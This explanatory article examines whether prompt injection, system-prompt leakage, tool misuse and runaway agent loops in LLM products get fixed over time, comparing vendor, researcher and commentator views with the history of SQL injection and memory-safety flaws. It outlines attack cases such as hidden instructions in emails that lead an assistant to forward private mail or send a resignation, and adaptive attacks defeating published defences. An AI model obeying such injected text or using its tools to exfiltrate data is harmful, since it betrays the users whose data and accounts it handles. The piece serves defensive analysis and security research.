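# Do Security Flaws in AI Tool Ecosystems Get Fixed Over Time?

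## The four flaws and what counts as a fix

Products built on large language models, such as chat assistants, AI browsers and coding agents, have had four recurring security flaws since 2022. They reveal their developers' private instructions. They follow instructions that outsiders hide in web pages, emails and plugins. Attackers misuse the tools connected to these products, and some of the products don't stop running. Vendors have responded with patches, retrained models and new safeguards, but security specialists still disagree about whether the flaws are going away.

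Most of the disagreement concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In December 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described a test in which no attack on a new model from Anthropic succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when Anthropic's added protective software was running. Within weeks, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a researcher's claim that an attack on the same kind of protection works 80% of the time.

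Some specialists hold both positions. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that prevention is impossible in the general case but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter under the post disputed that prevention is impossible, since a model with a different architecture might tell trusted text from untrusted. The incident record does not settle the matter either. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first again in August 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). People disagree partly because "fixed" can mean that one attack stopped working, that attacks in general work less often, or that they no longer do much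 harm.

### How a model-based product works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Everything else in a chat product is software around that step. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains how a program turns a conversation into a single token sequence. The program joins the messages end to end and, for most models, inserts control tokens, which mark whether the developer, the user or the model is speaking. The model's continuation of that sequence is the reply.

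The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from the user, usually comes first, followed by the user's message. The software adds to the same stream the text of any web page, document or email the product looks up, and whatever a tool returns. A lecturer's slide at UT Austin describes the user's request and an attacker's text as the same kind of tokens.

The markers offer only weak protection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage. They found that models infer the source largely from the passage's style, even when the marker indicates a different source. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts models with databases, where programmers can use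 parameterised queries to stop an outsider's data from running as a command. He writes that a model has no such separation between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

A model that produces only text cannot send an email by itself. To make that possible, the developer gives it descriptions of tools and the inputs each one takes. When a tool would help, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the values. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Software in the developer's program or on Anthropic's servers has to carry out the request, and it can refuse. If it carries out the request, it adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle continues as long as the model answers with tool calls, and a model running in such a cycle is called an agent.

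### One email, four flaws

An assistant that handles a small firm's email might have one tool for reading messages, another for sending them, and a system prompt that requires short answers in the firm's house style. When a user asks for a summary of a supplier's latest message, the software adds the system prompt and the request to the stream and calls the model, which writes a tool call to read the message. The software fetches the message and appends it, so the stream now holds text from the developer, the user and the supplier. The model then answers that delivery has moved to Thursday, without using the sending tool, which was available throughout. The cycle ends because the answer contains no tool call.

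Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse a very similar assistant in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. It has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it, but an outsider who can email the user has a great deal to gain.

The system prompt can leak because it is part of the text that the model continues, so a user's question or a passage in an email may lead the model to repeat it. For the office assistant, a leak would matter little unless the developer had put the mail server's password in the prompt or relied on a sentence in it to forbid mail to outsiders. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and that the real risk lies in the password or the missing check. An attacker can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by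 watching what the assistant refuses. OWASP's 2026 list has a wider category, hidden context exposure, which according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* covers any background text that an attacker can read back.

Hidden instructions arrive in a message from the supplier or someone posing as the supplier. Part of the text is written for the assistant instead of the person, perhaps in a form that people cannot see. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by the involvement of this third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Security researchers call the injection indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads. If the assistant's only tool were for reading, the worst result would be a false summary.

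With the sending tool, an attacker can do more with the same message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an attacker might want to get confidential information out, send mail in the user's name, or delete or hide messages the user ought to see. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The flaw that makes a tool call exploitable is in the software. Here, the tool accepted any recipient at any time, so the program carried out a request that nobody with authority had made. Some tool calls are exploitable for an older reason, which is that the tool passes its input to a command line or a database without checking it properly.

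The fourth flaw needs no attacker. Suppose the user asks the assistant to keep writing to a supplier until the supplier confirms a date, but the supplier's mailbox answers every message with an automatic reply. None of the replies is a confirmation, so the assistant keeps writing. The firm pays for every round, and the supplier gets a flood of mail. The obvious remedy is to count the turns. OpenAI's kit for building agents raises an error once the cycle exceeds a set number of turns. Anthropic caps the cycle for tools that run on its own servers, then hands the unfinished turn back to the developer's program. That program may send the turn in again, so the cap ends the loop only if the developer's program also stops.

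### Four outcomes

When a vendor announces that it has dealt with one of these flaws, the announcement can refer to any of four things:

- **Repaired**: the cause is gone, so variants of the attack fail too.
- **Reduced**: the cause remains, but attacks succeed less often.
- **Contained**: the attack can still succeed, but ordinary code outside the model limits the damage.
- **Relabelled**: the name, category or stated responsibility changed while the behaviour did not.

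The standard for a fix comes from conventional software. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, written for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, Stone (2021) counts a patch as complete only if it is both correct, leaving no way to exploit the flaw, and comprehensive, covering every place where the flaw occurs. That standard would be hard to meet for prompt injection. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises a passage as outside text, and so ignores any command in it however worded, from a model that recognises a familiar attack. Only recognising outside text would count as a fix. They argue that current defences rely on recognising familiar attacks and so fail against unfamiliar ones.

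The line between reduced and contained follows Microsoft's (2025) distinction between probabilistic defences, which lower the odds of an attack, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes. Anthropic called even the attack success rate of about 1% that it reported for an earlier model in browser use a meaningful risk, and wrote that no browser agent is immune. Containment starts from the assumption that some attacks will get through. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive that worker, so the company's systems cap the amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further, saying that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action.

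Containment leaves the cause of a flaw in place, but it can protect the person whose mail is at stake better than a defense that cuts an attack's success rate to 1%. An attacker who can send enough messages can eventually get past that defense, while a tight limit still holds on the thousandth attempt.

Relabelling a flaw is not necessarily dishonest. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. This is sensible, since all text in a model's input is there to influence its output. But a vendor's definition determines which flaws are counted. For example, three days after the original post, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that the attack behind the 80% claim was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the malicious website. The attacker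 had instead exploited the environment in which the agent worked. The correction seems right, but it means that a tally of prompt injections would omit this attack, even though the danger to users has not changed.

### Five tests

The easiest check is to run the published demonstration again. If it still works, the flaw remains, though its label may have changed. If it fails, that is only weak evidence of a fix, because vendors often block only the path the demonstration used, as Stone observed.

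So the next step is to try a variant of the flaw with the same cause. Project Zero counted 24 previously unknown flaws used in real attacks in 2020, and six of them were closely related to flaws already made public. Microsoft says that when it handles a report, it looks for the general class of problem as well as the reported case.

A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Many of the earlier evaluations had reused fixed lists of old attacks, which a defence can learn to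 block without getting better at blocking new ones. The new attackers had ample computing power and, in one part of the study, included more than 500 human contestants. The result therefore shows that these defences can be broken, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

It also matters whether code or the model's own judgement enforces the defence. A rule in the system prompt relies on the model's judgement. A filter that uses a second model to look for suspicious text also relies on judgement, even though it runs outside the first model, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class such filters as heuristics without guarantees. Asking the user to approve each action relies on human judgement, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions. Code can also enforce the wrong limit. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor whose conference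 talk appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), described attacks that a list of approved commands made easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on it.

Finally, a fix has to keep working in the next product or model. In a mid-2022 count that Security Affairs reported, Stone found that at least nine of 18 exploited flaws were variants of ones that vendors had already patched. She judged that fuller patches and regression tests, in which engineers rerun old attacks on each new version, could have prevented at least half of the 18. Checking that a fix lasts matters even more for language models, because resistance that comes from training belongs to one model, and a developer who swaps in another has to measure it again.

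### A blocked phrase and a removed permission

Suppose a researcher shows that a certain email makes the office assistant forward private messages to a stranger. One vendor responds with a filter that rejects any email containing the phrase the researcher used. Another vendor changes the program so that it disables the sending tool for the rest of the task once the assistant has read a message from outside the firm. The assistant can still write a draft, but the user must send it. The second change follows David C's recommendation that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

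| Test | Blocked phrase | Removed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Published demonstration | Fails | Sends nothing |
| Variants with the same cause | Reworded messages work | Send nothing |
| Adaptive attacker | Gets through by rewording | Can distort the summary or draft, but cannot send it |
| Code or judgement | Code, which checks wording | Code, which checks the action |
| Next product or model | Still open to rewording | Holds with a new model; fails if a new tool can also send data out |

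Both vendors could truthfully announce that the demonstration no longer works and that code enforces the change, but their code checks different things. David C points out that an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways, so the filter has at best reduced the flaw, and probably by very little. Removing the permission contains the flaw, although the injection itself still succeeds in the sense that the model may follow the stranger's text and write a misleading draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user may miss information concealed in an outgoing message. The second vendor's honest users can also no longer leave the assistant to answer outside mail unattended.

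## Four views on whether these flaws get fixed

Vendors, researchers and commentators hold four main views on whether these flaws get fixed. They disagree about how much protection better models can provide, how much has to come from ordinary code, and whether either can keep up as agents spread.

### The hardening view

People who hold the hardening view think vendors are fixing these flaws as models and products mature, just as software makers fixed earlier ones. Most of them work at the companies that build the models, and they point to falling attack success rates. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5 that the largest safety gains for agents were in resistance to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said this excited him more than any other score and called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 25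 July 2026). The Decoder went further with a headline about solving browser injection, but that result depended on protective software that Anthropic had added.

Anthropic calls that software auto mode. It scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and before the agent acts, a second model checks whether the action fits the user's request. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a test the company commissioned from an outside firm. A month earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison (2026) that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

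Anthropic compares auto mode with the person who would otherwise approve each action. Users approve 97% of such requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request partway through a coding session, and 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment also used openly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about the disguised ones an attacker would choose.

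Holders of this view expect attack success rates to keep falling because vendors can now automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company built to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker writes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, revises it based on the response and tries again. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the injections that worked. Unlike outsiders, the attacker model can read the agent's private reasoning, and it improves as the underlying models do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes later work of the same kind, with the stated aim of making safety scale alongside capability.

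Automated search helps only if the resistance it builds carries over to attacks the vendor has not seen. Anthropic has some evidence that it does. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the software in response. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

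Even these companies promise low risk rather than no risk. When it released Opus 4.5, an earlier model, Anthropic described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" and said it was aiming for agents that could do high-value tasks without significant risk from it. The auto mode announcement still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The design view

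On the design view, these flaws get fixed only where code outside the model enforces a limit. Simon Willison, an open-source developer and prominent advocate of this view, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, like the office assistant with its sending tool. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison (2026) wrote in June that the only way to solve the trifecta is to cut off one of the three. He thinks outside communication is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

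He was praising Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Injections can still reach the model and distort its answers. But the limits apply whatever the model outputs, so an attacker can't turn them off by manipulating it. Auto mode does depend on a model's output, and in March 2026 Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by such protections. The odds over repeated attacks support him. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance would be lower if the vendor noticed the failed attempts and stopped the attack early, and higher if the attacker learned from them.

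Willison accepts that training helps. In June 2026 he discussed a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an AI assistant to reveal a secret by email, and none succeeded. He took this as a sign that the labs' training is working, but said he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. When Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the auto mode announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack through a malicious software package.

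Others have worked out how to build such limits. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH, with one of the first major publications on the approach, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues with a follow-up offering designs for different situations. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of the trifecta's properties in a session unless a human approves. In November 2025, Tim Kellogg proposed that developers label each tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action, then keep the two colours apart.

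These rules depend on accurate labels, and Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools. Removing one property is also not always enough. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, called the trifecta and the rule of two helpful heuristics but said that researchers had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

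### The residual-risk view

On the residual-risk view, nobody can eliminate prompt injection, so companies and users have to manage it as they manage fraud or phishing. OpenAI took this position on 22 December 2025, when it announced a security update for Atlas. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of injections. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

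OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it may never be fully solved. In the next sentence, which got less attention, the company said it was optimistic about reducing the real-world risk by finding attacks early and responding fast. It wants to make attacks difficult and expensive. It also asks users to keep the agent logged out of websites when possible, check its requests for confirmation and give it narrow instructions.

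Two weeks earlier, on 8 December, David C had made a similar case for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He argues that engineers can't fully repair a language model, though they can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He advises organisations to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

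Schneier agrees that prevention is impossible in general but says it is improving in specific cases. He posted this remark on 31 July 2026 under a set of results showing Opus 5 ahead of its rivals. If he is right, attackers' success rates could keep falling for years without reaching zero for every possible attack.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison with scams misleading and argued that OpenAI was shifting responsibility onto users. It reasoned that scams exploit human inattention, which people can learn to correct, whereas prompt injection exploits the way language models work, which only their makers can change. That is a fair complaint about OpenAI's advice to users, but most of the company's announcement concerns work it does itself. David C also reaches much the same forecast as OpenAI from the workings of the model alone,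 so the forecast doesn't depend on the comparison. OpenAI made the comparison again in March 2026, writing that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. This similarity doesn't settle who is responsible for stopping the attacks.

### The exposure view

On the exposure view, vendors fix individual flaws, but new tools and permissions add risk faster than the fixes remove it. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the 80% claim against auto mode, offered an explanation in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison (2025) recommended. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and it relaxes a little more, until the unsafe practice is part of its culture. Some accounts partly blame this process for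 the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rehberger sees the same process at AI vendors. They treat a model's output as reliable even though it is unreliable, especially when an attacker is involved. This usually works, so they let agents take more consequential actions with less human oversight. He writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

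Fogel made the related point in June 2026 that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. He called for monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, because attacks can unfold in minutes or hours. The same month, Willison described a simple case in which Meta had connected a support chatbot to Instagram's account recovery process, and people took over accounts by asking the chatbot to change the email address. He thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that the mistake was giving the chatbot that power.

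The exposure view can hold even if attack success rates fall. Suppose a vendor cuts the rate from 5% to 0.5% while the number of hostile messages its agents read rises from 1,000 to 20,000. Successful attacks double from 50 to 100, and each may do more harm if the agents have also gained new tools.

Anthropic's figures on user behaviour fit Rehberger's account. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic cites these numbers as a reason for auto mode, which at least checks the actions that people let through without review. Someone who shares Rehberger's worry could reply that auto mode also encourages people to leave agents running unsupervised for longer.

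### Where the views are compatible

Many of the people quoted here hold more than one of these views. David C takes the residual-risk view, but he also tells developers to concentrate on deterministic limits. The privilege rule he recommends came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer. He also warns that a wave of breaches may follow as companies build generative AI into most of their applications, which is close to the exposure view. Rehberger's advice for coding agents belongs to the design view. He recommends running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of it. OpenAI trains its agent against new attacks but doubts that they will ever end. It also offers Lockdown Mode and concedes that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

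Such combinations are consistent because the views mostly concern different quantities. Attack success rates can fall without reaching zero, and total harm can grow while they fall. All of this can be true while one product has a strict limit.

The main disagreement is over whether an agent with the whole lethal trifecta should run unattended when models are the only defense against an attacker. Anthropic now considers this safe enough to be the default for most Claude Code users, arguing that the realistic alternative is a tired person clicking "approve". Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he and Rehberger still want a sandbox around the agent. David C would ask whether the system's owner could tolerate the attacks that get through.

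### Seven points on which they part

The table below lists seven points on which the four views lead to different predictions. People who hold these views have published few explicit forecasts, so most of the predictions are inferred from their stated positions.

The most basic question is whether there is a boundary to enforce between instructions and outside text. The commenter who disputed Schneier's claim of impossibility added that the paper it relied on was about jailbreaks rather than injected text. Advocates of the design view don't need to settle that dispute, because they put the boundary in code around the model.

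Vendors sometimes reclassify a flaw instead of fixing it. In November 2025, Google's list of "known issues" for its coding tool Antigravity included data theft and code execution through injection. Google therefore paid no reward for new reports of either, although it said it was working on fixes. Such a list warns users, but it can also make a flaw seem normal.

It is also unclear how much credit a vendor deserves for closing one route for leaking data. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher had got a user's name, city and employer out of Claude through a gap in the rules on which links it may open. Anthropic then closed the gap. How much progress that was depends on how many similar routes remain.

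People disagree about how long the resistance gained from training lasts. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, argued that a model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same for months, so an attack that works once will keep working until the vendor changes the weights. OpenAI tries to address this by finding attacks before attackers do and retraining quickly. It also reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That could mean the models have become robust or the tests have become too easy.

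Limits outside the model reduce what users can do with it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended Lockdown Mode only for people at higher risk, because it removes some functionality. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be because keener users adopted it first. If limits get in the way of work, people may turn them off.

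Repairs also have to reach other products. A vendor can update its own hosted service for everyone at once, but the update doesn't fix a competitor's product. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, and by the middle of the month he had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others. Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that all of these tools had classic prompt injection problems, almost three years after people began discussing such problems.

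Finally, the public record may not settle the matter. Willison has predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, though he says he very much hopes he is wrong. Such a disaster would be strong evidence against the hardening view, but if Rehberger is right, a year without one would be little evidence against the exposure view. A fairer test would track the number of successful attacks as agents spread.

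| Point | Hardening view | Design view | Residual-risk view | Exposure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a boundary to enforce? | Models will learn one that users can rely on | Only code around the model can provide one | Current models will never have a complete one | New tools and permissions will keep cutting across it |
| Does redefining a flaw count? | Rarely matters, because the behaviour will usually change too | No; the attack will work until code blocks the action | Sometimes, if it helps users to manage the risk | No; more flaws will become "expected behaviour" |
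| Does closing one exit count? | Yes; new exits will become rarer | Only if the rule covers every exit of that kind | Yes; each closure raises the attacker's costs | Briefly; the next feature will open another |
| Does training bring lasting resistance? | Yes, including against unseen attacks | No; adaptive attackers will still get through | Partly; rates will fall but stay above zero | Rates may fall while successful attacks increase |
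| Do outside limits cost too much? | Often; better models will make many of them unnecessary | No; most useful work can continue within them | It depends on how much harm the user can tolerate | Vendors will loosen them to compete |
| Do patches spread? | Yes, through central updates and shared methods | Only where shared software has the limit built in | Unevenly, so organisations must keep monitoring | Vulnerable new products will outnumber repaired ones |
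| Can the public record settle it? | Yes, through repeated independent tests | Tests can expose a weak defence but can't prove a strong one | Partly, through losses over many years | Not while a lack of disasters passes for security |

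## Comparison with earlier software flaws that were fixed

The hardening view rests partly on a comparison with older software, in which some flaws that once seemed permanent became much rarer. Engineers found ways to remove the cause of SQL injection, in which a visitor's input to a website runs as a database command, and of a family of mistakes in how programs use memory. Both cases are encouraging evidence that such methods can work, though people may adopt them slowly, as they did with SQL injection. In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix.

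### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. The easiest way to write the program is to paste whatever the visitor types into a command, between quotation marks, and send it all to the database as one piece of text. A customer named O'Brien can break this program by accident, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same mistake to read or change the entire database.

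Jeff Forristal, a security researcher also known as Rain Forrest Puppy, wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection in 1998, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). Parameterised queries remove the flaw. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and the database works out what the command will do. The program supplies the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. Nothing the visitor types, including an apostrophe, can change the command. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker.

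The remedy for SQL injection has been available in MySQL, a widely used database, since June 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The two US agencies issued this alert because attackers had just used SQL injection against a file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reported that the security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected.

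SQL injection persists because a parameterised query protects only the command that uses it. A programmer can still paste input into a command, and usually nobody notices because the command works in ordinary use. Some developers try to strip dangerous characters from the input, which CISA and the FBI call brittle and often easy to bypass. The agencies want software makers to supply libraries that use parameterised queries by default, and to check each code change for commands with input pasted into them.

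Placeholders also generally stand for values, not for parts of the command itself. In February 2026, GCVE, a public vulnerability database, published a critical SQL injection flaw in the part of a command that sets the order of results in FacturaScripts, a business accounting program. A program that lets users choose the order usually has to check their choice against a fixed list, because a placeholder can't stand for that part of the command.

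SQL injection persists more than 20 years after MySQL adopted a full repair. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before, and GCVE lists 28,615 vulnerabilities of this type. David C, however, writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rarely seen in websites. These sources may be describing different software, since a flaw can become rare on large, well-kept websites while thousands of small programs still contain it.

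The dates give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about AI. MySQL still had no parameterised queries four years after Forristal's article, so the lack of a fix for prompt injection in 2026, four years after it was named, doesn't prove that one will never come. But by David C's dating, the worst years for SQL injection came after the fix was available. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

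### Memory-safety flaws in Android

C and C++ programs manage memory directly, so a programmer's mistake may let a program write past the end of the space it has set aside. An attacker who controls what is written may be able to take over the program. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty code or by stopping the program before it does damage.

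For decades, vendors patched memory-safety flaws one at a time, added safeguards that made them harder to exploit, and built tools to find them. Google (2024) concluded that these efforts had strengthened products but were expensive and insufficient. Around 2019, its Android team began switching to memory-safe languages for new code and left most existing code unchanged except for bug fixes.

Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, the first year they weren't the majority, according to LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*. The share fell to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). It rose slightly in 2023,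 when Google received unusually many vulnerability reports. For 2024, Google projected 36, based on 27 by September.

Google concedes that the correlation doesn't prove the new languages caused the fall. It had also improved its tools for finding bugs in C and C++. But other projects that used those tools saw no such major shift, so the change of language is the most likely explanation. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. Because the Rust figure rests on a single case, the true rate could easily be several times higher, but it would still be far below the rate for C and C++.

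The repair did not reduce the overall number of Android vulnerabilities. Google was still reporting about 20 a month in 2022, much as in 2019, but they had become less severe. In 2022 memory-safety flaws were only about a third of the total but 86% of those Google rated critical, so reducing them matters more than reducing most others.

Much of what AI vendors do about prompt injection resembles the older methods that Google found insufficient. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, may be very good at hunting flaws, but it finds injections that already work. The equivalent of a memory-safe language would prevent a whole class of injections, including ones nobody had thought of yet.

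### Does old code grow safer?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that patching had done little to improve it.

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each one back through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about two-thirds of the original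 flaws had been found by the end of the period.

OpenBSD's old code was improving, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the original flaws. The result also depends on how hard people were looking, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure. They chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD had shown no improvement, less careful projects would presumably have shown none either. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. The number of flaws per line of code fell over time in both. New code was not reliably safer than earlier new code had been, so most of the gain came from repairing existing code.

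A larger study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), was less reassuring. It examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated when each flaw entered the code from the history of the lines that developers changed to fix it. This method is unreliable for a single flaw but fairly accurate on average. Flaws survived for about four years on average, but the average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven or more in some other projects.

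The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the average flaw lasts λ years and nobody adds new ones, the number remaining after t years falls by a factor of e^(t/λ). With an average of 4.1 years, five-year-old code has about 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With an average of 2.5 years, which Google used to simulate a project like Android, it has about 7.4 times fewer. Google could therefore leave its old C and C++ code in place, because once most new code was safe, the flaws in the old code dwindled as people found them.

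Most of the 11 projects had made no such change, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that their developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws. The flaws that developers fixed were getting older, by about 43 days each year. The distribution of lifetimes kept the same shape, though it should have changed if developers were adding fewer new flaws and working through a backlog. One hopeful sign was that in some projects the code as a whole was ageing faster than the flaws in it, which suggests that the oldest parts were becoming sound.

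The same study gives reason not to expect too much from fuzzing tools, which search for bugs automatically by feeding a program odd inputs to make it fail. One such tool has led developers to fix more than 3,000 bugs in Linux, yet Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no noticeable change in how long Linux's memory flaws survived. Many of the bugs it found never received a CVE, so the data may understate the benefit. Still, fuzzers kept finding very old flaws in code people had already fuzzed heavily.

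Language models are unlikely to mature in this way. OpenBSD's old flaws dwindled because 61% of its code stayed the same for seven and a half years and because most fixes removed a flaw for good. Vendors often replace a model within months, and retraining changes its behaviour throughout, not just where someone found a problem. Vendors can use the attacks they have collected to train the next model, so some experience carries over. The ordinary code around a model, such as its tools and permission checks, could mature as OpenBSD did if developers left it unchanged for long enough.

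### Is there no line between instruction and data?

David C argues that language models don't internally separate instructions from data, so they have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He concludes that engineers should stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as a confused deputy. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who accept it may rely on a fix that doesn't exist.

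He overstates the contrast with databases, because SQL didn't always keep instructions and data apart either. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* quotes an explanation that SQL injection is possible because SQL "makes no real distinction between the control and data planes". When a program pastes a surname into a command, the database receives a single piece of text, much as a model does. Commands and data were separated by changing how programs send them to the database.

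This weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can determine exactly what a command will do before it receives the surname. A model has no such stage and, as Ye and colleagues found, identifies who is speaking largely by style. David C's first step holds up as a description of current models.

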